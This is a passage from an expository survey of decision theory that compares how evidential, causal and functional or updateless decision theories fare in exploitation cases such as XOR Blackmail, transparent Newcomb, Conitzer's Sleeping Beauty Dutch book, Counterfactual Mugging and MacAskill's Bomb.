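
A peppermint could save the box buyer in the same way. If someone had offered him one on the Saturday before the seller's forecast, his best policy at that point would have been to refuse both boxes, because she would have predicted a commitment to buy either one. He would then decline on Tuesday, whereas he buys if no one offers him the peppermint.

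Oesterheld and Conitzer add a case in which the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision. The couple share a bank account, beliefs and a decision theory. Under ordinary CDT, she pays 20 cents to keep the boxes away from her husband. It isn't clear how policy-CDT should apply to her, because the policy would have to cover the choices of two people.

An agent that follows Schwarz's best-equilibrium version can't always rely on its own plans. In Schwarz's Two Buttons example, an agent decides whether to press one button and then whether to press another, and it is certain that a predictor has foreseen both choices. If the predictor expected the agent to press only the first, the agent gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If the predictor expected anything else, the agent gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. The only stable plan is to press both. But once the agent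 has pressed the first button, pressing the second and leaving it alone are both stable, and leaving it alone is better because the agent can then expect $12 instead of $10. The agent therefore abandons the only plan it could rationally have chosen, though nobody takes its money.

Rothfus's plan-based theory satisfies Spencer's Guaranteed Principle in Two Rooms, but Rothfus shows that valuing present and future acts alike isn't enough to satisfy it in general. Satisfying the principle also doesn't necessarily make the agent richer. If the Frustrater is right 75% of the time, a planner who enters Room 2 to take a box gives up $35 for an average of at most $25.

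## How evidential decision theorists lose

An EDT agent turns down the boxes in Adversarial Offer and walks away from Armstrong's repeated game. In Ahmed's Insurance it takes only the opaque box and expects to gain $55. It does well in these cases because it treats its choice as evidence about the forecast. The same reasoning makes it lose money when someone arranges for paying to be evidence of good news.

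### Blackmail by news

In an older objection to EDT, smoking is harmless, but a brain lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. EDT seems to imply that someone who would enjoy a cigarette should abstain, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Ellery Eells's reply, known as the tickle defence, is that the smoker can already feel the desire, and once she has taken it into account, lighting the cigarette gives her no further evidence of the lesion.

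An AI system would know its own goals, so it could use this defence too. Benya Fallenstein (2014) therefore looked for a case where self-knowledge doesn't help, in *Exploiting EDT*. An EDT agent that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who is very good at predicting such agents finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher could sell this information, but it can't be worth more to the agent than its expected loss of $600,000.

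The researcher predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million if asked, and sends an e-mail only if either there is a scandal or the agent will pay, but not both. The e-mail explains the whole procedure and asks for the money. If the agent receives the e-mail and pays, there is no scandal, and it loses $100 million. If it receives the e-mail and refuses, there is a scandal, and it loses $150 million, so an agent that follows EDT pays.

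*Cheating Death in Damascus* and Yudkowsky and Soares use a domestic version called XOR Blackmail, after the logician's "exclusive or". A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000, and the letter asks for $1,000. If the predictor makes no mistakes, there are four possibilities:

| | The house is sound | The house has termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | A letter comes and she loses $1,000 | No letter comes and she loses $1,000,000 |
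| She would refuse | No letter comes and she loses nothing | A letter comes and she loses $1,000,000 |

Once the letter has come, EDT compares only the two cases in which a letter is sent, and it prefers losing $1,000 to losing $1,000,000. But someone who would pay gets the letter, and so pays the fee, every time her house is sound, and never gets it when the house has termites. As *Cheating Death in Damascus* points out, people's willingness to pay makes no difference to how often they have termites. With Fallenstein's figures, an agent that would pay loses an average of $100.2 million, compared with $600,000 for one that would refuse.

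CDT refuses, because paying can't remove termites. Policy-choosing theories refuse too, because someone who would refuse gets no letter when her house is sound.

The scheme works even with an imperfect predictor. Suppose 1% of houses have termites, and the predictor is right about 99% of the people who would pay and 99% of those who would refuse. A reader who pays has about a 0.01% chance of termites, while a reader who refuses has a 50% chance. Her expected loss is about $1,100 if she pays and $500,000 if she refuses, so an evidential decision theorist still pays.

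Among people who have received a letter, the ones who pay are far better off, and an evidentialist can cite this in defense of paying. But the blackmailer chose who got the letters, and she never writes to refusers with sound houses, so the comparison leaves them out. Two-boxers similarly object to comparing one-boxers' boxes with their own. When everyone is counted, though, one-boxers end up richer in Newcomb's problem, while people who follow EDT end up poorer in the blackmail case.

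Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the tickle defence does not help, because an EDT agent that knows itself perfectly still pays. Allowing only ratifiable choices does not help either, since paying still looks best to an agent that expects to pay. The agent is safe only if it gives paying a probability of zero, in which case EDT cannot assign a value to paying.

In a comment on Fallenstein's post, Demski considered a tickle defence but found it implausible. An agent that knows it is the paying type might conclude that the researcher expected it to pay, whatever it does now. Refusing would then leave the chance of a scandal unchanged, so the agent would refuse. Demski objected that an agent that imagines refusing will probably also imagine that the researcher predicted the refusal. The defence would work if the agent knew the prediction, because its choice would then give it no further evidence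 about the scandal. Similarly, a homeowner who learned that the blackmailer had expected her to pay could infer from the letter that her house was sound, and keep her money.

The blackmailer therefore has to know more than the homeowner about both the termites and the homeowner's choice. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) states that the blackmailer uses information the homeowner can't get. But the homeowner knows how the scheme works, because the letter sets out the rules, and she could have worked out beforehand that people who pay lose more.

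Fallenstein originally called the scheme a way to "money-pump" EDT agents. A commenter suggested that it was better understood as getting EDT agents to pay for managing the news, and thought of a money pump as something that could extract any amount by taking an agent repeatedly around a loop of preferences. Fallenstein admitted not having considered whether the term fitted, and changed the wording. The change was right, because the agent makes only one payment, its preferences aren't circular, and the researcher needs a new rumour to collect again.

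Demski also noticed that if an EDT agent heard about the scheme in advance, it would send the researcher's e-mails to spam and block the researcher's calls, because it wouldn't want the service that it later pays for. Fallenstein compared this to a CDT agent that, before the predictor examined it, would buy a potion to stop itself from lifting more than one box.

CDT agents are also vulnerable to blackmail. In another case from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher releases a computer virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher releases the virus only when sure that the agent will pay. A CDT agent pays once the virus is out, so the researcher releases it. An EDT agent that has seen proof of the virus also pays, for the same reason.

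### Paying not to know

Blocking the researcher's e-mails is a way of avoiding information. EDT agents will also pay to avoid information, as Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an EDT agent that sees the million in box B takes both boxes. It already knows what is in B, so its choice is no longer evidence about that, and it prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. It also takes both if B is empty. A predictor who is right 99% of the time will therefore usually leave B empty, and the agent averages $11,000. An agent that would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million, but take it otherwise, averages $990,010.

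Before it sees the boxes, the EDT agent would pay up to $979,010 to bind itself to the better rule, even if the predictor has already made her forecast. A CDT agent would do so only before the forecast.

If it can't bind itself, it may buy a blindfold. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a case called Optional Newcomb, in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. The predictor foresees both whether the agent pays and how many boxes it takes. If she is right 99% of the time about the number of boxes, the results are:

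| The agent's decision | What it does afterwards | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Let the experimenters reveal the contents | Takes both boxes | $11,000 |
| Pay $1 not to know | Takes only the opaque box | $989,999 |

An EDT agent would pay any price below $979,000 to avoid learning what is in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming, because economists usually assume that free information can't be expected to harm a rational agent, who could always ignore it. An EDT agent can't ignore it, because once it knows what is in the box, it will take both boxes.

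The agent could have kept its dollar by letting the experimenters speak and then taking one box anyway. It pays because it foresees that it wouldn't take just one. The CDT buyer who spends 20 cents on Monday to avoid Tuesday's boxes is in much the same position, and Isaacs and Levinstein accept the same explanation of the payment. They think the case is troublesome for EDT but not decisive, since it can be sensible to pay to protect oneself from one's own later choice.

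### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Frank Arntzenius's counterexample to EDT, published in 2008, shows information costing an EDT agent money over and over. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. Before each game, Mary has to bet on one of the teams, with these results:

| | Red Sox win | Yankees win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Red Sox | +$2 | −$1 |
| Bet on the Yankees | −$2 | +$1 |

Just before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win or lose. Suppose she hears that it will win. A winning bet on the Red Sox pays $2 and a winning bet on the Yankees pays $1, so EDT favours the Red Sox. If she hears that it will lose, the Red Sox are still better, because she will lose $1 instead of $2. She bets on the Red Sox every time and averages

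0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

Someone who always bet on the Yankees would gain an average of 70 cents a game. Mary would also have bet on them if the predictor had said nothing, so according to EDT she should pay up to $1.40 a game to avoid hearing the announcement. Arntzenius concludes that the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument also counts against EDT, because in his comparison CDT agents ignore the announcement, bet on the Yankees and get rich.

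That comparison is a little generous to CDT. A CDT agent that is sure it will bet on the Yankees, and hears that it will lose the bet, should conclude that the Red Sox will win. Betting on the Red Sox then looks better by CDT's standard, so the agent has the same trouble settling on a choice as the man in Damascus.

Ahmed, who wrote a reply with Huw Price, argues that the long-run averages no longer matter once Mary has heard the announcement. He compares her to someone deciding whether to have a medical check-up. Imagine that people are ill in 90% of the weeks in which they have a check-up and in only 10% of the other weeks, because people tend to go when they feel unwell. Suppose the results are worth:

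| | Well this week | Ill this week |
|---|---|---|
| Have a check-up | 1 | 0 |
| Don't have one | 2 | −1 |

On average, people who stay at home get 1.7 and people who go get 0.1. But someone who has been fainting all weekend should go, because the averages for everybody are a poor guide for someone who already has symptoms. Similarly, Ahmed says, Mary knows whether her bet will win or lose, and the Red Sox are the better choice either way.

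This explains why EDT advises Mary as it does, but the comparison fails because Mary's betting habits affect how often she is told she will lose. Going to the doctor on Monday doesn't affect whether someone fainted on Saturday, and being the sort of person who goes doesn't make fainting more common. Mary, however, hears "you will lose" before 90% of games because she is the sort of person who bets on the Red Sox. If she always bet on the Yankees, she would hear it before only 10%.

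The predictor's announcements also restrict which betting strategies Mary can have. Suppose she plans to bet on the Yankees if told she will win and on the Red Sox if told she will lose. When the Red Sox are going to win the game, neither announcement can be true. If the predictor says she will win, she bets on the Yankees and loses, and if he says she will lose, she bets on the Red Sox and wins, so he would have to stay silent. Isaacs and Levinstein find it odd to have predictions about whether bets will win, and also object that the example shows a loss only in the long run.

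Mary makes the same poor bet many times. People have called this a money pump, although she never trades in a circle. The bookmaker who takes her money needs no special knowledge, because he offers the same terms before every game. Only the predictor has to know the result and how she will bet, and he tells her more than the bookmaker knows.

### The ostrich

David Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but don't think Newcomb's problem proves it, because functional decision theory also recommends taking one box, for reasons unrelated to the choice's news value. In Optional Newcomb, the agent at least gets something for its money, since not knowing changes what it does next. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore construct a case in which nothing depends on the information.

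Captors toss a fair coin without showing it to their prisoner, John. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before he finds out, a machine shows him a red or green light in each of two rounds. The light is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the machine so that any later light is also red. His captors erase his memory after he makes his choice. He is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

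John sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, there is a 90% chance that the coin landed tails. But if he is someone who pays, he may be in the second round and have rigged the light himself, in which case its color is not evidence about the coin. Paying is therefore evidence that the red light is less informative about the coin than it seems.

The size of the difference depends on a dispute about how to reason when one doesn't know what time it is. On one minority view, John learns only that he sees red at least once. The chance of torture is then about 84% whether or not he pays, so under EDT he should keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by making one light bright and the other dim, with a second coin deciding the order, so that John never has the same experience twice. When he sees a dim red light, the chance of torture is 90% if he doesn't pay and about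 86.7% if he does. Under EDT he should then pay, as long as he would give up a dollar or two to lower his chance of torture by that much.

But the coin has already landed, and the captors torture half of the people who pay and half of the people who don't. The only difference is that someone who pays loses an average of $1.09 and sees more red lights. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns customers the day before a migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends false warnings. Each warning becomes less alarming, but the customer has just as many migraines. EDT wouldn't recommend buying the false warnings in advance, but it recommends that John pay now because paying is evidence that he also paid earlier.

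The captors make the offer whenever the light is red, which John can see, so they don't exploit any private knowledge, and a machine could make the offer for them. The case also has no predictor, apart from John's ordinary confidence that he would do the same thing twice. This makes it harder to dismiss than XOR Blackmail, which is why Isaacs and Levinstein prefer it. They also think it avoids a weakness in Wells's case against EDT, where the two agents compared have different expectations about their own choices and so don't face quite the same problem.

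Ahmed denies that EDT is ostrich-like. He argues that an ostrich-like theory would recommend taking a pill that made one believe everything was wonderful, and that EDT would not, because taking the pill isn't evidence that anything is wonderful. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that EDT would refuse the pill. They object that EDT pays for a warning light to become less informative, whether or not that makes it ostrich-like. They also concede that EDT might give John different advice if it allowed only ratifiable choices, but such a rule sometimes forbids every option, as it does for the CDT buyer in Adversarial Offer.

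### A Dutch book against Sleeping Beauty

The prisoner's situation resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about belief. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. "Halfers" say that when she wakes she should think heads has a probability of one half, and "thirders" say one third.

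Christopher Hitchcock found a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday a bookmaker sells Beauty a $15 ticket that pays $30 if the coin landed tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a $10 ticket that pays $20 if it landed heads. A halfer thinks all these prices are fair. If the coin lands heads, she pays $25 and collects $20, and if it lands tails, she pays $35 and collects $30, so she loses $5 either way.

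An EDT halfer avoids the Dutch book by declining the ticket. She assumes that if she buys a ticket now, she buys one every time she wakes, so she would gain $10 after heads but lose $20 after tails. Rachael Briggs proved that halfers who follow EDT and thirders who follow CDT are both safe from Dutch books in problems of this kind. Some philosophers still rely on EDT to protect halfers. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) argues that CDT is the wrong theory for the problem. Schwarz instead defends a CDT halfer who loses $5 on a similar pair of bets, arguing that she controls only the bet in front of her.

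Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty always has the same information when she wakes. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, drops this assumption. The experimenters now always wake Beauty on both days, and she still forgets Monday. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. Another decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Conitzer gives no currency, but dollars will do:

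- **The Sunday ticket** costs $20 and pays $42 if Tuesday's room is grey.
- **The waking ticket** costs $24 and pays $33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour. The bookmaker offers it whenever she wakes in a white or black room, but never in a grey one.

If Beauty buys every ticket, she loses $2 however the coins land:

| Monday's room, then Tuesday's | Sunday ticket | Waking ticket on Monday | Waking ticket on Tuesday | Total |
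|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | +$22 | −$24 | Not offered | −$2 |
| White, black | −$20 | +$9 | +$9 | −$2 |
| Black, white | −$20 | +$9 | +$9 | −$2 |
| Black, grey | +$22 | −$24 | Not offered | −$2 |

Both theories recommend the Sunday ticket, which costs $20 and is worth $21. Now suppose that Beauty wakes in a white room. This rules out the last row, and the other three are equally likely, whether she is a halfer or a thirder. There is a two-thirds chance that her other room is black. CDT values the waking ticket on its own:

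2/3 × $33 − $24 = −$2

A CDT agent declines, keeps the Sunday ticket and expects to gain $1. Under EDT, buying the ticket in a white room is evidence that she also buys it in a black one. If her other room is black, she will therefore gain $9 twice, and if it is grey she will lose $24 once:

2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4

So she buys it. She does the same in a black room, and her loss of $2 is certain.

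Viewed from Sunday, always buying the waking ticket is a mistake, because it gains $18 half the time and loses $24 the other half, for an average loss of $3. When she wakes in a white room, she counts the black rooms in which buying the ticket makes money, but leaves out the black room in the last row, where it loses money, because she knows she isn't in that row.

### Does white tell her anything about black?

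Beauty could avoid the loss by denying that what she does in a white room is evidence of what she would do in a black one, since the two situations give her different information even though they are mirror images. Conitzer thinks this denial is unreasonable. Someone who sees Kim being kind to a person on her left would expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless there was a special reason not to expect it. Beauty might have such a reason if a brain scan had shown that she uses entirely separate parts of her brain to decide in white and black rooms. But a scan could also show that the colour of the room has no effect on her decisions, and one case in which EDT goes wrong is enough for the argument.

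She also doesn't have to be certain that her choices match. If c is the probability that they do, EDT values buying at 12c − 8 dollars more than declining, so she buys whenever c is above two thirds. When c is one half, her choice is no evidence about the other room, and buying is $2 worse than declining under both EDT and CDT.

The bookmaker has no information advantage. To decide whether to offer the waking ticket, he needs to know only the colour of the room, which Beauty can see. He could take the same drug as her and forget Monday too. Beauty will buy the tickets even if she knows his whole strategy from the start. Hitchcock also described bets that exploit a thirder, but the bookmaker has to offer one of them only on Monday, so he must know what day it is, which Beauty doesn't. If she knew his rule, she could infer the day from the offer and would refuse it.

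The argument doesn't depend on memory loss either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two people who think alike, share a bank account and can't communicate. One wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in a black one. Each buys the waking ticket because she expects the other to buy it too, and the joint account loses $2. Conitzer is more cautious about this version because it is less clear that a sure loss for two people shows that either is irrational. However, the two want the same thing, unlike the players in a standard prisoner's dilemma.

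Conitzer suggests that evidentialists might retreat to a narrower theory that treats an act as evidence about brain lesions and predictors but not about the agent's other choices. It isn't clear how to do this coherently. Evidentialists would also give up one of EDT's attractions, which is that it doesn't need a list of permitted kinds of evidence.

### When EDT keeps to its plans

Demski's claim that EDT is consistent over time seems hard to reconcile with the above. He argues that an agent looking ahead multiplies the value of each later act by the probability of reaching that choice, which doesn't change which act is best. This argument works only if the act makes no difference to the probability of reaching the choice or to outcomes in the agent's other possible histories.

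The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the payoffs depend on the agent's policy, shows how the argument can fail. An agent that would leave the $1,000 behind has a 99% chance of seeing a full box, while an agent that would take it has a 1% chance. Since this probability is no longer the same for every option, leaving the $1,000 can be worse by $1,000 once the agent sees the full box but better by $979,010 in expectation beforehand. Similarly, a homeowner with a sound house gets the blackmailer's letter only if she would pay, and the announcements that Mary hears depend on how she would respond to them. All of these cases require someone to know what the agent would do.

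Conitzer's bets are a counterexample to Demski's argument that involves no such person. The payoffs depend only on the tickets Beauty actually buys, but her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black room, including on a branch she has already ruled out. On Sunday she cares about that branch, but in the white room she no longer does. Demski's argument therefore also requires that the agent's choices on different branches not be evidence about one another.

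Evidentialists can reply that changing one's mind isn't a fault when one has learned something. The homeowner has received a letter, and the agent in the transparent version has seen the money. Ahmed gives a similar answer to the two-boxers' argument about a friend who has seen inside box B. He thinks that choosing with the friend's information and choosing without it are different problems, and that there is nothing wrong with choosing differently in them. Causal decision theorists can't easily object, since according to Yudkowsky and Soares, some of them, including Joyce, say that it is rational for CDT agents to change their minds over time too.

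The reply is reasonable when different observations would have led to different choices. It is weaker when the agent knows in advance that it will abandon its plan whatever it learns. This happens in Optional Newcomb, where an agent told what is in the opaque box will take both boxes, although beforehand it would have liked to commit to taking one. The reply is weaker still for Sleeping Beauty. Monday's room is always white or black, so she knows on Sunday that the bookmaker will offer her the waking ticket at least once and that she will buy it. If she could, she would pay him up to $3 on Sunday not to offer it.

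## Theories that choose whole policies, and a problem built against any theory

Sleeping Beauty buys the waking ticket, although on Sunday she would have paid the bookmaker not to offer it. A policy-choosing theory removes this conflict because the agent picks its policy using the beliefs it had before it learned which situation it was in. The best-known examples are functional decision theory (FDT) and the older updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

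### What the agent varies and what it holds fixed

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write three theories in the same notation. Let D be the agent's act, R the rule that produces it, O what the agent has observed and U the value of the result. The expression do(D = d) means setting the act to d from outside, so that only the effects of the act change. Each theory maximises a different average:

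- EDT: E[U | D = d, O = o]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), O = o]
- FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

FDT sets the rule instead of the act, so everything that depends on the rule changes too, including the forecast of a predictor who has worked out what the rule recommends. Its formula also omits the observation O, which is why people call such theories "updateless". A rule can prescribe different acts for different observations, but the agent doesn't use its observations to decide which rule is best.

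In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill suspects that this leads to silly choices. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and prefers hummus. A theory that relies on the earlier beliefs would seem to recommend avocado. Demski replies that the best rule beforehand was to choose whichever sandwich the person turned out to prefer, which is hummus. The best rule departs from ordinary updating only when what the agent would do in one situation affects what happens in others, as in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

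On FDT, more things also depend on the agent's decision. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the predictor and the agent to two calculators that are both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but someone who imagines a different answer to the sum should imagine both displays changing. Likewise, an FDT agent that imagines two-boxing also imagines that the predictor expected it. It doesn't imagine changes in things that are only correlated with the act. A lesion that makes people want to smoke doesn't depend on the output of anyone's decision function, so an FDT agent that enjoys smoking will smoke.

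Choosing whole policies is not enough without this wider kind of dependence. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of their computer-virus threat in which the researcher copied the agent's original program before the agent could rewrite itself. A CDT agent that chose policies would still pay the $100 million, because nothing it does now can influence a copy the researcher already has. If the agent were sure that the copy would not rewrite itself, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being modified to refuse. A UDT agent treats the copy's decision as its own and refuses, so it never receives the threat.

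### How policy-choosing agents handle the earlier offers

In Adversarial Offer, when an FDT agent imagines buying B1, it also imagines that the seller probably predicted this. It expects to lose 25 cents on either box, so it declines. The table shows what an agent that chooses its policy in advance would do in some of the other cases, if the predictors are as accurate as before.

| Case | What the agent does | Average result |
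|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out | Refuses both offers | $0 |
| Ahmed's Insurance | Takes only the opaque box and bets that the predictor was right | +$55 |
| XOR Blackmail | Refuses to pay | Nothing lost to the blackmailer |
| Mary's baseball bets | Always bets on the Yankees | +$0.70 a game |
| Conitzer's tickets for Sleeping Beauty | Buys on Sunday and declines on waking | +$1 |

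These results have a general explanation. If refusing every offer costs nothing, that policy has an expected value of zero by the agent's initial beliefs, and the agent won't adopt a policy with a lower one. Demski describes UDT as optimal for problems with a single decision-maker, in the sense that no policy has a higher expected value by the agent's initial beliefs. That is nearly true by definition, and it protects the agent's money only if refusing is in fact free and the agent is right about which forecasts depend on its policy.

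The second condition may fail because, as MacAskill points out, a predictor needn't run anything like the agent's decision function. She might just know that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. Demski suggests that FDT's defenders could accept that recommendation.

But the same answer would cost them money in Adversarial Offer. A seller might forecast purchases from patterns in people's past choices, as the rock-paper-scissors program does. If an FDT agent treats her forecasts as independent of its decision, it will value the boxes as CDT does, buy one and lose 25 cents on average. It avoids this loss only if such forecasts count as depending on its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for determining what depends on what, and they call this perhaps the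 largest open problem for their theory.

### Paying on a coin that has already landed

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which choosing by one's earlier beliefs has an obvious cost. Omega, a trustworthy and perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the money.

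Before the toss, the agent expects a policy of paying to be worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that UDT therefore recommends paying, while CDT and EDT recommend keeping the $100. Nesov rules out the ordinary reasons to pay by specifying that the agent hadn't heard of the game before the coin landed, so it couldn't commit in advance, and that it will never meet Omega again.

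At the moment of payment, this fits the definition of exploitation, because the agent knowingly hands over $100 and could have walked away. Before the toss, however, Omega expects to lose $4,950 to an agent that would pay, so nobody could profit on average by offering this game honestly. A swindler could collect $100 from every such agent by pretending to toss the coin, but this would mean deceiving them about the rules.

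The case for paying is stronger in a symmetrical version. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. An agent that always pays ends up $9,900 ahead on either result, while one that always refuses gets nothing.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) doubts that such cases give policy-choosing agents a practical advantage. A CDT agent that hears about a game in time can commit to paying and do just as well as they do. In Nesov's original case the agent can't commit, but paying costs it $100 and brings it nothing. DiGiovanni expects competition to work against agents that pay in those circumstances.

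### A bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill argues against FDT with a problem called Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but Left contains a bomb that will burn the person to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the person and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the person would take Right. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note saying that she had predicted Right.

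FDT recommends Left because a policy of taking Right always costs $100, while a policy of taking Left is fatal only if the predictor errs. Left is the better policy for anyone who values their life at less than 100 trillion trillion dollars. CDT and EDT recommend Right because the agent can see the bomb in Left. MacAskill argues that any plausible theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome.

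Demski answers that FDT's recommendation is optimal by the probabilities that define the problem. He thinks anyone who describes a decision problem should be able to say how agents get into it, and should judge a theory by how its followers do across that whole process. Out of a trillion trillion people who would take Left, about one burns and the rest save $100. This defends the policy well, but MacAskill is asking about the one person who can see the bomb.

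*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that the person can't be certain of burning, because the predictor ran a simulation and the person can't tell whether they are the real one or the simulated one, whose choice of Left would keep the bomb out of the box. This argument replaces MacAskill's case with one where the outcome is uncertain, and it doesn't apply if the predictor uses a method other than simulation.

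A commenter on MacAskill's post points out that he doesn't say what the simulated person sees. If the simulation sees no bomb, it will take Left whatever the policy for seeing a bomb is, so under UDT someone who sees a bomb should take Right. If the simulation does see a bomb, a person who cares only about their own fate still has a reason to take Right, because taking Left will burn them if they are real and only save someone else $100 if they are simulated. UDT can't represent this selfishness, because it counts the real person's $100 as a benefit to the simulation too. The commenter thinks the argument is stronger for humans than for AI systems.

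Bomb shows how much an agent may give up for a policy that was a good bet, but it is not a case of exploitation, because nobody profits from the explosion. MacAskill suggests that FDT is about which decision procedure to have, while CDT and EDT assess individual acts. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) takes up this suggestion and proposes the new name in its title. On this reading, the two verdicts on Bomb would be compatible, since committing to Left could be wise even if taking Left after seeing the bomb is not.

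### Schwarz's one-dollar blackmail

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to FDT with a more ordinary example. A man can avoid ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay. The man is sure nothing like this will happen to him again. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane, since the man has already been threatened. But Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

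Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT agents get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on which people one compares. Among people who have received the threat, followers of CDT do far better. In the population as a whole, selfish followers of FDT may do better because they receive fewer threats. A commenter argues that the comparison across the whole population is the relevant one. Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however they arose.

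For that test, Schwarz needs to compare what each act would cause in the recipient's situation, which is CDT's own standard. Counting only the people who received a letter would also favour paying in XOR Blackmail, which he doesn't want to recommend.

Schwarz also describes a case where FDT agents seem to do worse by any standard. In Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. Under FDT, he should therefore have children, although his decision can't affect his own birth. The commenter objects that the story leads to an infinite regress, since each unhappy father needs an unhappy father. Schwarz answers that the link between the two choices only has to be probable.

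An agent can also get the benefits of refusing blackmail without giving up CDT. Schwarz points out that a CDT agent with a vengeful streak would rather ruin the blackmailer than submit. Such an agent prefers to refuse even after it has received the threat, so a blackmailer who knows this will leave it alone.

### What has a proof behind it

Schwarz's more technical objection is that FDT asks the agent to suppose something impossible. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, and in ordinary logic anything follows from denying such a fact. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may well be true.

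Soares and Fallenstein show how the difficulty arises in a precise version of UDT. The procedure lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it searches for a proof that some policy would lead to it, and it adopts the first policy for which it finds one. In the virus case, it finds a proof that refusing leads to a loss of zero but no such proof for paying, so it refuses.

The procedure can go wrong when it assesses a simple program that always chooses "Low". It can prove that this program never chooses "Medium", and derive from this that choosing "Medium" would lead to the best outcome. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen proved that UDT avoids this error when it assesses its own choices. If UDT could prove that it never adopts some policy, it would adopt that policy, contradicting the proof. It therefore picks the best policy for which it can prove an outcome. But the procedure needs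 an unlimited ability to check whether proofs exist, and it doesn't handle chance.

No comparable theorem supports the broader claims for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from examples, and say only that they have failed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

### Threats and first moves

Refusing threats is a good policy only if it makes threats less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who demands $1,000 from an agent and, if it refuses, will publish material that costs them $1,000,000 each. She tries to threaten only people who will pay. If she mistakenly threatens 0.09% of the people who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent then refuses, even after receiving her letter. If her error rate is above 0.1%, it pays.

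So the blackmailer earns more from FDT agents by being less careful. If she threatened everybody without making a forecast, and they knew it, each FDT agent would pay $1,000, as CDT and EDT agents would. Strictly speaking, this isn't exploitation, because the victims can't refuse without a loss. For the same reason, UDT's guarantee about free refusals doesn't apply.

In a game that Soares and Fallenstein credit to Vladimir Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. Each receives the number of dollars they wrote if the numbers add up to 10 or less, and otherwise they both get nothing. The UDT agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human has heard this, concludes that the agent will adapt to anything, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, which gains it a dollar. The agent has better information but gets the smaller share, because the human committed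 to a number that doesn't depend on what the agent does.

Two agents that both understand this face a new problem, which DiGiovanni compares to Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. An updateless agent can deliberately ignore what the other side has demanded, so that nobody gains by demanding a lot. If both agents do this and both demand most of the prize, the result is the equivalent of a crash.

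One proposed solution is to demand a fair share and reject unfair offers. DiGiovanni argues that this prevents conflict only if nearly everyone adopts the same policy, or if the other side adapts to it. Sharing a decision theory wouldn't guarantee either condition, because two agents may start with different beliefs and model the situation differently. This is an argument about incentives, not a theorem, but it shows that choosing policies doesn't by itself settle who gives way.

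### Skalse's boxes

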